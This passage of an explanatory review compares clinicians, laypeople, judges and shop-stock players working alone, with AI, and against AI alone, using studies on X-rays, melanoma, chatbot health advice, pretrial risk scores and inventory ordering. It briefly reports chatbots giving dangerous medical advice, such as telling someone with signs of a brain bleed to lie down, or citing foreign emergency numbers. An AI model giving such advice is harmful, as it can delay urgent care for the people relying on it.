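The table compares assisted clinicians with each baseline, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the share of the gap closed, as for the diagnosis trials, and is calculated from the two differences.

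| Setting | Readings | Assisted minus unassisted | Assisted minus AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray without history (design 2) | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 24% |
| X-ray plus history (design 2) | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 14% |
| X-ray without history (design 3) | 875 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 43% |
| X-ray plus history (design 3) | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 40% |
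| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 68% |

Two gains are too small to distinguish from zero, both in X-ray settings with history. Assisted clinicians trailed the AI alone in every setting, so no setting could pass the intersection-union test. The AI's lead is clear in five settings, but in the melanoma setting without explanations it is 1.9 standard errors from zero, so assisted clinicians may have been about level with the AI there.

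The small gains on X-rays may differ from Agarwal and colleagues' finding of no average improvement because the two analyses cover different sets of readings and measure error differently. For example, if the AI's advice reduces one radiologist's error from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises two others' from 0.1 to 0.2, the total error is unchanged but the total squared error falls from 0.83 to 0.57. The Brier score could therefore improve if the AI moderated a few bad mistakes while making many good readings slightly worse.

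Khosravi and Huo point out that some clinicians judged the same case more than once. An earlier reading may therefore have affected a later one, particularly in design 3, where the assisted reading always came second. Gains were larger in design 3 than in design 2, as they would be if a second look helped, but the standard errors are too large to be sure.

### The melanoma study

The two melanoma settings come from *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Trust and Confidence in Diagnosing Melanoma*, a 2024 study by Chanda, Hauser, Hobelsberger and colleagues in *Nature Communications*. Clinicians judged possible melanomas without help, with AI support, and with AI support that included an explanation. The researchers also recorded the AI's prediction for each case, so Khosravi and Huo could add an AI-alone comparison.

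The AI's lead over unassisted clinicians was about 0.104 here, compared with 0.017 to 0.043 in the X-ray study, so clinicians had more to gain. They also closed more of the gap with the AI. The lead is nearly the same in the two melanoma settings, which suggests that both use the same unassisted readings as their baseline.

Explanations did not improve accuracy. Clinicians gained 0.0836 without them and 0.0713 with them. The difference is about one standard error, so it doesn't show that explanations did harm, but the result doesn't support adding them to improve diagnosis.

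### What the classifier did not see

The radiologists had the patient's history in some conditions, but CheXpert never did. This breaks Meehl's rule that both sides should work from the same data. Large training sets of histories are much harder to assemble than large sets of X-rays, because privacy law requires someone to review each history by hand before developers can use it.

The scoring added to the AI's disadvantage, because its answers were compared with verdicts that the Mount Sinai specialists had based partly on the history, which the AI did not have. Radiologists in the conditions without history faced the same problem.

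Even so, the AI scored higher than assisted radiologists who had the history. Those radiologists had all the AI's information, plus its answer and the history, but would have done better on average by copying its probability. The AI's lead was smaller than when radiologists had no history, falling from 0.0175 to 0.0143 in design 2 and from 0.0246 to 0.0157 in design 3. We would expect a smaller lead if history helps radiologists, but both changes are well within the margin of error.

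The mismatch is realistic for a hospital deciding whether to install this AI, because the hospital's radiologists would have the history and the AI would not. It matters more for predicting whether radiologists will still add anything in future. Agarwal and colleagues found that having the history improved radiologists' average accuracy, while seeing the AI's probabilities did not. An AI that could use the history might remove this advantage, the only one they clearly measured.

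## Members of the public asking chatbots for help

In the chest X-ray study, radiologists had a patient history that the AI lacked. People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms also know more about the case than the AI does, since it has only what they type. Unlike radiologists, they may not know which details matter.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical advice to patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

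### The self-assessment study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people make that decision. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups, each balanced to resemble the national population. Three groups used a chat interface running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

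Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old student who got a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Others involved the common cold, gallstones or a blood clot in the lung. Every scenario also included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

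Participants answered two questions:

- **Level of care:** Which service do you need? The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance.
- **Relevant conditions:** Which medical conditions did you consider relevant to that choice?

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

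For the AI-alone condition, the researchers gave each model the full text of a scenario and asked it the same two questions, 60 times per scenario. They added this condition after preregistering the rest of the study.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
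| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% in each group | under 44.2% in each group |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about 43% |

The control group's 48% is an upper limit calculated from two other results. People with chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs (95% CI 1.45 to 2.13).

People with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one, and no better at choosing a level of care. The study found no weak complementarity on either question, whereas the doctors in the vignette trials scored at least slightly higher with AI than without it. For level of care, the reported test results imply that each chatbot group was within 2 points of the control group, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Chatbots may have helped or harmed a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. People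 in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Bean and colleagues say on their project website that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. Their results support that for naming conditions, but not for choosing a level of care, which determines whether a sick person gets treatment.

The models' scores for naming conditions should also be read with some caution, because the question asked for all relevant conditions and did not penalize wrong ones, so a longer list was more likely to be marked correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested in conversation, 34% were on the doctors' list. If each suggestion independently had that chance of being right, a list of five would include a right answer 87% of the time. Some of the 60-point gap between the models and their users may therefore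 come from the length of the lists.

The level-of-care question allowed only one answer, so the length of an answer could not affect the score. The models averaged 56.3% on this question, about 13 points above the participants, though Llama 3's lead over its users could have been due to chance. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, also found that language models had a modest advantage on this kind of decision. Across studies, they were right 58% to 76% of the time, and laypeople 47% to 62%.

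### Where information went missing

When the models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Some information was lost between the participant and the model, and more was lost between the model and the participant's final answer. At most about half of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition can have led to a correct answer.

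Command R+ did worst alone and best when people used it. The reversal could be chance, because the margins of error are about 6 points, but it is a reason not to choose a chatbot for the public by its score on complete cases. The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with each model.

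To see what was going wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

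In the headache scenario, where the cause was bleeding around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, since the messages were very similar, but they also note that only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly. That detail may explain the difference, but the first answer was still wrong, because the doctors' list for this scenario included meningitis, which also needs urgent treatment.

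The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on one minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended that someone in the UK call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

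Participants were hardly any better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about 34% of them correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. Some participants seem to have judged suggestions by their tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

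A few participants corrected the model. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant steered the conversation to the right conclusion. The study can't give an uptake rate because it didn't record what participants thought before the conversation.

### Simulated users as a substitute

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested whether such simulated users would have predicted their results with real people. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, describe the scenario in everyday language and answer the same two questions with help from one of the three models. They ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total.

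The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. They also behaved far more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. If it had worked perfectly, real people would have scored 10 points higher on any scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For level of care, they scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each comes from only ten scenarios, but even the top of each margin of error is well below 10 points.

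One likely reason is that the simulated patient has the whole scenario in its input and a good deal of medical knowledge, even when instructed to act as if it has none. It can list relevant symptoms that a worried person, or a participant skimming a page of text, might leave out.

Studies outside medicine have found similar problems with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The simulators gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate people more realistically. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that models playing users write predictable, cooperative and well-organised messages.

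Developers can make user simulators more realistic by copying what real users leave out. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that reveals minimal, partial or full information in its first message, in proportions based on nearly 11,000 real health conversations. Copying these omissions alone would not reproduce the other half of the problem, in which people are given the right answer but don't use it.

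### Novices with language models on biology questions

Incomplete descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because people using AI also do worse than the AI alone when they have a written question to give it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models help people with little biology training do work that could be misused. Researchers in this area call the improvement over people without AI "uplift", which is the same comparison as weak complementarity.

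The 57 participants used either several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or the internet without any language model. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. All the work was on a computer, so the study does not show what novices could do in a laboratory.

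Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. The abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% CI 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Novices with language models outscored novices with the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks, and outscored experts on three of the four that had expert scores. On most benchmarks where the data allowed a comparison, the best model working alone scored highest.

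The novices' win over the experts is less striking because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models, while the novices had up to an hour and a half for questions of the same kind. The novices' results on these questions also come from only ten people, whom the researchers alternated between conditions instead of assigning at random.

Comparisons with the models alone can overstate or understate the models' ability. Taking the best of several models for each benchmark sets a high bar, because the winner may partly have been lucky. On one long task, however, two models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal, which lowered the models' average. A refusal doesn't show what a model knows, and a novice who gets one can rephrase the question or try a different model. Zhang and colleagues also left out part of that task's instructions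 for the human participants, so they marked people and models on slightly different criteria.

Assisted novices beat even the best model on one benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, but this is weak evidence that they added anything of their own. A few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the benchmark early. There were only 18 questions, with one participant for each.

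Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of novices with access to the models tried to verify the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Participants who deferred more tended to score higher, which fits under-reliance. But the researchers did not randomize how much people deferred, so the pattern could also arise if more capable participants recognised good answers and accepted them.

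When judging the current risk of misuse, the most important score is the one people achieve with the models. The models' scores when working alone suggest that the uplift could grow even without better models, as people learn to make fuller use of existing ones.

### An AI-alone condition that interviews the person

In Bean and colleagues' study, "AI alone" means a model that receives a complete written case prepared by doctors, which patients at home don't have. The 94.9% average measures how well the models perform with complete input, not whether they can get the same information from a layperson. *MedClarify* (2026) found that a model's diagnoses became less accurate when researchers hid one type of information at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory results, from written cases.

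To separate what the model never learned from what people didn't use, researchers could add an arm in which the model has to question the person:

1. A participant reads a scenario, as before, but their only job is to answer the model's questions.
2. The model opens the conversation and decides what to ask and when it knows enough.
3. The model commits to a level of care and a short list of conditions, and the researchers score that answer with nobody changing it.

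The drop from the full-case score to the interview score would show how much is lost in gathering the information. The further drop to the score of people who have the same conversation and then answer for themselves would show how much is lost because people don't use the advice. The conversation scores in Bean and colleagues' study are only a rough substitute for the interview score, because participants led the conversations and a model got credit for mentioning a condition in passing.

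Such an arm needs participants, so it costs far more than running a prompt 60 times. Trained actors would give consistent answers, while laypeople would forget and misunderstand things, as real patients do. Either might have to invent an answer when the model asks about something the scenario doesn't mention. Real patients wouldn't need to invent answers, but researchers would have to find out what was wrong with each of them and protect them from bad advice.

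Most existing tests of this kind use simulated patients. In *AgentClinic*, a model plays the doctor and can question a simulated patient or request test results, up to 20 times in total, before giving a diagnosis. GPT-4o diagnosed 34.2% of cases correctly and Llama 3 diagnosed 19%. Three human physicians averaged 54%, with a margin of error of 28.5 points. These figures are not directly comparable with the 94.7% and 99.2% that the same model families scored when given the full scenario in Bean and colleagues' study, because the cases and scoring differ.

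*MentalHospital* (2026) tests clinicians and models in the same psychiatric interviews with virtual patients, so both have to find out what is wrong. On objective measures of clinical competence, 14 medical trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the best specialised medical model, and eight experts scored 37 points higher. But the best models matched or beat the experts on ratings of empathy, diagnostic rigour and treatment. These patients were simulated too, and Bean and colleagues' experiment is a good reason not to assume the results would hold with real patients.

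A model could still score low in an interview because it never asks for the key detail, or because it gets the detail and misinterprets it. *Hx2Dx* (2026), another benchmark in which models conduct the consultation, examines which of these explains the failures of weaker models. Better questions would help only with the first problem.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks people for missing details before it answers. In a randomized, blinded comparison, people asking about their own health rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. Those ratings don't show whether the advice was more accurate or whether people made better decisions. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes,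 although they were no better at choosing a level of care and were worse at naming the condition.

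## Judges with a pretrial risk score

In the chest X-ray study, specialists gave a verdict for every patient, so researchers could check the AI's answers as easily as the radiologists'. Bail decisions are harder to check because some outcomes are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how much a three-way comparison can still establish and applied their method to a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Unlike most of the medical studies, their 2025 article in *PNAS* found no sign that the AI alone would do better than the judge.

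### The trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. This decision doesn't fully determine who goes home, since some people pay the bail and others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

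The algorithm in the trial was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history but not their race or gender. It rates the person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each on six levels, and flags some people as at risk of committing a violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. This recommendation is the "AI" in the study, although the system that produces it is more like Meehl's statistical formulas than a chatbot.

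The trial randomized whether the judge received the PSA in each case. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 948 with the PSA and 943 without. These are interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### The selective labels problem

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the person would do on a signature bond. For the outcome of a new arrest, there are two possible errors:

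- **A miss (false negative):** the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then has a new arrest.
- **Unnecessary bail (false positive):** the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond.

Courts can count how often a signature bond turned out to be a mistake, but not how often cash bail was unnecessary, because no one sees how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision-maker's own choices determine which cases have a known outcome.

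The AI-alone arm has the same gap in cases where the AI recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash. Khosravi and Huo suggest replaying the task to recover a missing arm, but a replay here would only produce the same recommendation.

Estimating the missing outcomes from people with the same score whom the judge did release could make the algorithm look better than it is. If the judge demanded bail because of something worrying that the score leaves out, the people who had to pay were riskier than those released with the same score.

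### What randomization identifies exactly

This example has 100 arrestees in each group. The outcomes are made up, but the category sizes are close to those in the trial.

| Score recommends | Judge decides | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54 (12 new arrests) | 57 (13 new arrests) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9 (unknown) | 6 (unknown) |
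| Cash bail | Signature bond | 21 (8 new arrests) | 18 (6 new arrests) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 16 (unknown) | 19 (unknown) |

To find out whether the score helps the judge, we compare the two groups:

1. **Count the misses.** There are 20 without the score and 19 with it.
2. **Count the people correctly released.** On a signature bond, 55 people had no new arrest without the score, and 56 with it.
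3. **Use the randomization.** Because chance formed the groups, about the same number of people in each, N, would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The judge therefore demanded unnecessary bail from N − 55 people without the score and N − 56 with it.
4. **Subtract.** N cancels out, so the score prevented one unnecessary bail decision.

The judge makes two fewer errors with the score. We know this without knowing how many errors the judge made in either group.

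This reasoning needs two assumptions besides randomization. The first is that the score affects the outcome only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This would fail if the judge told arrestees their scores and this changed their behaviour, and it could fail if the score led the judge to add conditions that the analysis leaves out, such as drug testing or monitoring. The second is that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. If a judge learned the score's patterns and applied them to unscored cases, the difference between the two groups would look smaller than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

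The comparison requires no assumptions about how the judge decides. It holds even if the judge relies on information that appears in no record.

### Why the score alone has only bounds

The score alone and the judge working without it give the same answer in 70 of the 100 cases in the unscored group, so only the outcomes of the other 30 can affect how the two compare.

In 21 cases, the score recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcomes are known. Eight of these people were arrested again, which makes the score right in their cases and the judge right in the other 13.

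In the other nine cases, the judge required cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. If k of these nine defendants would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, the score alone has k − 8 more misses and k + 4 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge.

Using the unscored group alone, k could be anything from 0 to 9, but the scored group narrows the range. The score recommended a signature bond for 63 people in each group. In the scored group, the judge released 57 of them, of whom 13 had a new arrest and 44 did not. The 63 people in the unscored group should be similar, so if all were released, at least 13 would have had a new arrest and at least 44 would not. Of the 54 the judge did release, 12 had a new arrest and 42 did not, so at least one of the other nine would have had a new arrest and at least two would not. That leaves k between 1 and 7.

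| People among the nine who would have a new arrest (k) | Extra misses by the score | Extra unnecessary bail | Extra errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest without the second group) | −8 | +4 | −4 |
| 1 (lowest with both groups) | −7 | +5 | −2 |
| 7 (highest with both groups) | −1 | +11 | +10 |
| 9 (highest without the second group) | +1 | +13 | +14 |

The score may make up to two fewer errors than the judge or up to ten more, so these bounds don't show which makes fewer errors in total. But in every row, the score results in more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions do.

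Which system is better depends on how bad each type of error is. Suppose an unnecessary bail decision is w times as bad as a miss. The score's total weighted error then exceeds the judge's by (k − 8) + w(k + 4). The judge is certain to be better only if this difference is positive even when k = 1, which requires w above 1.4. The score is certain to be better only if it is negative even when k = 7, which requires w below about 0.09. For values of w in between, we can't tell from the data which is better.

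The bounds are narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often, and researchers can narrow them further by accounting for other facts about each case. In the trial, the judge demanded cash against the score's recommendation in 9.4% of the unscored cases. Without the second group or any other information, the range for the difference in error rates would have been nearly 19 percentage points wide.

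The method works for any algorithm that researchers can run on the recorded cases, even if no judge saw its output. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test a language model as well as the PSA.

### What happened when the judge saw the score

The judge's decisions conflicted with the score in 30.1% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 24.5% when the judge could, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), so the judge did pay some attention to it. But the judge demanded cash bail about equally often without the score (25.2% of cases) and with it (25.6%).

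Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, the share of misses or the share of unnecessary bail decisions. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The trial found no weak complementarity and no clear evidence that the judge knew when to override the score.

### Replacing the judge

The score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, with cash bail recommended in 36% of all cases. When the outcome was a new arrest, following the score alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge saw the score. The difference in misses, where defendants released without cash bail were arrested again, was not statistically clear.

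Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied the weight of an unnecessary bail decision relative to a miss from 0.01 to 100. They found the judge clearly better whenever an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as a miss. The score was not clearly better at any weight in that range, even when a miss counted 100 times as much as unnecessary bail.

This result counts against the algorithm, but it is narrower than the abstract's statement that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance". The article calls the judge preferable when the cost of unnecessary bail is "about the same as or greater than" that of a miss, but a ratio of 1.78 is well above equal. For someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad, or that a miss is worse, the data on new arrests don't show whether the judge or the algorithm is better.

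In the 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that, for new violent crime, the judge did better than the score if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a miss. The judge therefore did better even when the two errors counted equally. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

The score did worse than the judge most clearly for non-white arrestees, for whom its overall error rate on new arrests was significantly higher. The comparison was inconclusive for white arrestees and for women.

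The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model, in the judge's place. They told it it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the same facts the PSA uses, and asked it to choose release or cash bail and explain why. Llama 3 would also have imposed unnecessary bail clearly more often than the judge, overall and in every subgroup, and there was no clear difference in misses.

This is evidence against using Llama 3 in this way, but not against language models in general. The researchers report one prompt, which listed the risks on each side but did not include the rate of new arrests or instructions for weighing the two errors. They also gave the model none of the other information available at the hearing.

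The best ways to combine the judge and the PSA didn't help much either. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for rules on when to show the judge the score and when the judge should follow it. For new arrests, both rules used the score only for people with fairly high risk ratings and the violence flag. Showing it only in those cases would reduce the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. Following it only in certain cases would improve the worst-case result by 0.4 points.

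### Why earlier bail studies favoured algorithms

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used machine learning to predict what defendants would do if released. Their work is the best-known evidence that an algorithm can outperform bail judges working alone. In the 2017 working paper, they reported similar results in a national dataset. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that a key problem was that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal.

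Researchers without a randomized score can use the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that cases reach judges more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers let an algorithm pick ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. Every outcome they need is on record because the people in both groups were actually released. This tests whether the algorithm chooses the extra detentions well. Predicting how it would do alone, including with people whom even lenient judges detain, takes further assumptions.

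*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who already received an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random.

| | Ben-Michael and colleagues | Kleinberg and colleagues | Angelova and colleagues |
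|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Randomized trial in one county | Records of past judges' decisions | Records of judges' overrides |
| Algorithm | PSA formula, or Llama 3 | Machine-learning prediction | Algorithm that judges could override |
| Main measure | Misses and unnecessary bail | Crime by released defendants | Misconduct by released defendants |
| Basis for the comparison | Chance decides who gets a score | Chance assignment to judges who differ in strictness | Chance assignment to judges who differ in strictness |
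| Favoured | The judge, depending on the costs of errors | The algorithm | The algorithm, against 90% of judges |

The results can all be true. In Angelova and colleagues' study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but a single county's court might happen to have a judge like the other 10%. The PSA is also a simple formula, and a model trained on a large set of local cases may be more accurate.

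The choice of measure can also change whether the judge or the score looks better. If three of the nine unknown people in the invented example would have had a new arrest, the score would release 63 people, 15 of whom (24%) would have a new arrest, while the judge released 75 people, 20 of whom (27%) did. The score has the lower arrest rate among released people, but it makes two more errors than the judge, with five fewer misses and seven more unnecessary bail decisions.

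A harsher system usually does better on crime among released people and worse on unnecessary bail. Comparing two systems that demand bail equally often separates accuracy from harshness. If one demands unnecessary bail in one more case than the other, it also misses one more person who would commit a crime, so which system is better doesn't depend on how the two errors are weighted.

The Dane County comparison used the recommendation unchanged, which was for bail about 11 percentage points more often than the judge required it. Given that gap, the score alone could have avoided adding unnecessary bail only by reducing misses by 11 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against replacing the judge's decision with this recommendation, but weaker evidence that the PSA is worse than a judge at ranking people by risk, because a county could set the second formula to recommend bail less often.

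The trial requires fewer assumptions than the earlier studies to assess whether the tool in use should replace the judge. The earlier studies can give more precise answers about algorithms, but those answers depend more on how well differences between judges substitute for an experiment.

### What a prediction of new arrests leaves out

The analysis counts a decision to require cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested again on a signature bond. But the person might be arrested again even with cash bail, in which case bail takes their money or freedom without preventing the arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To judge decisions by whether bail prevents a crime, researchers would need to consider what each person would do under both decisions, which generally requires stronger assumptions.

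The analysis also treats each outcome separately. If a judge demands bail because a person is likely to miss court, the analysis of new arrests counts that decision as wrong if the person would not have been arrested again. The same problem affects the score, because its recommendation combines all three risks. A new arrest is also only a proxy for a new crime, since it depends on whom the police catch.

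Judges also weigh the harm that jail does to the person, and can choose the amount of bail or add conditions such as a stay-away order. The trial reduces all this to a choice between two options. Kleinberg and colleagues also stressed that using predictions requires researchers to specify the payoffs of different outcomes and the link between a prediction and a decision.

These omissions don't show that a judge's broader view leads to better decisions. Some jurisdictions require bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a prediction covers more of the task there. A judge who claims to weigh other things may also be making the errors that Angelova and colleagues found.

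*Triage Score* (2026) addresses some of these problems with a second randomized trial of the PSA, in Utah. It evaluates the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone under a range of values for the different outcomes. It also uses a language-model method to account for the contents of probable-cause affidavits, the written statements that justify an arrest. These affidavits may contain information that a judge can use but that is not among the PSA's inputs.

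Ben-Michael and colleagues' slides for a 2025 talk add that we may want to keep a judge because we want to "hold someone, rather than something, accountable", which accuracy scores don't measure. Accountability can also distort decisions, because a judge's mistake is visible when a released person commits a violent crime but not when bail was unnecessary. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges being able to blame the recommendation if a release goes wrong. If so, a recommendation can change their decisions without giving them new information about the defendant.

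## Two studies in which people and AI together beat both

Two recent experiments, one on ordering stock and one on programming, found that people with AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. In most of the medical studies, by contrast, doctors using AI scored below the AI alone, and in Dane County seeing the risk score did not improve the judge's decisions.

### Ordering stock for a shop

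Baek and colleagues ran their experiment in a classroom, where 69 volunteers played a computer game about managing the stock of one product. In each period, the player decides how many units to order. Orders arrive after a delay, and the player loses any sale the stock can't cover. Each unit sold earns a fixed profit, and each unit left over costs a fixed amount to store. The game used sales figures from real products of the clothing chain H&M.

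Players could play three instances, each with its own product and a fixed sequence of sales and deliveries. In the second instance, the product was a blazer, which sold less in summer and more towards autumn. In the third, some orders never arrived, and players had to work that out.

A standard ordering formula advised every condition. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the average and standard deviation of all past demand.
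2. Set a stock target that covers expected demand until a new order arrives, plus a safety margin. The margin is larger when a lost sale costs more than a leftover unit.
3. Subtract the units already in stock or on order.
4. Order the difference, up to a cap of roughly one period's demand plus a margin.

Suppose demand averages 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 25, orders take four weeks, and the profit on a unit is four times the weekly cost of storing it. The target is 5 × 100 + 0.84 × √5 × 25, or 547 units. A shop with 400 units in stock or on order is 147 short, but the cap is 141, so the formula gives an order of 141.

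The formula assumes that demand is stable and that every order arrives as promised. If an order goes missing, it keeps counting those units as on their way. In one test problem, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on order. A language model given the same problem identified several overdue shipments, counted only 390 units, and ordered 210.

The AI was a language model that received the formula's recommendation and could override it. The main results are for Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. The researchers randomly assigned each player a different condition for each instance, and ran the AI-alone condition 100 times per instance.

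| Condition | Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| People with the formula (the study's "human alone") | Person | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula (the study's "AI alone") | Language model | 0.482 |
| People with the formula and the language model | Person | 0.534 |
| Language model with the formula, and a person who can send it guidance every four periods | Language model | 0.464 |

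The score is the player's profit divided by the profit from selling every unit customers wanted and never storing any. A loss counts as zero. If customers want 1,000 units at a profit of $4 each, the maximum profit is $4,000, and a player who sells 800 units and pays $1,000 for storage scores 2,200/4,000, or 0.55. Because a score of 1 would require knowing future demand, 0.534 is a better result than it looks.

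People who had the language model's recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better baseline's 0.484. (The 0.484 is slightly above the language model's 0.482, probably because the researchers picked the better baseline separately for each instance.) The researchers tested the gain by resampling the players 10,000 times and recalculating it each time, which gave a p-value of 0.0001.

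The team also beat each baseline separately, which is the safer test. It scored 0.068 higher than people with only the formula (p = 0.00025), and the evidence that it beat the language model was stronger (p = 0.000009). The researchers registered their hypotheses before the experiment.

### What people added to the language model

To see what people contributed, Baek and colleagues compared players' orders with the language model's recommendations in each period. Players often departed from the recommendation just after a jump in demand. For the blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In the instance with missing orders, the model sometimes failed to detect the losses and followed the formula, while players ordered more.

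The language model is better than the formula at the same things: spotting shifts in demand, using knowledge of the seasons and noticing lost orders. People and the language model reasoned in similar ways but did not always make mistakes at the same time. The comparison shows when people disagreed with the model, but not how much profit each disagreement earned.

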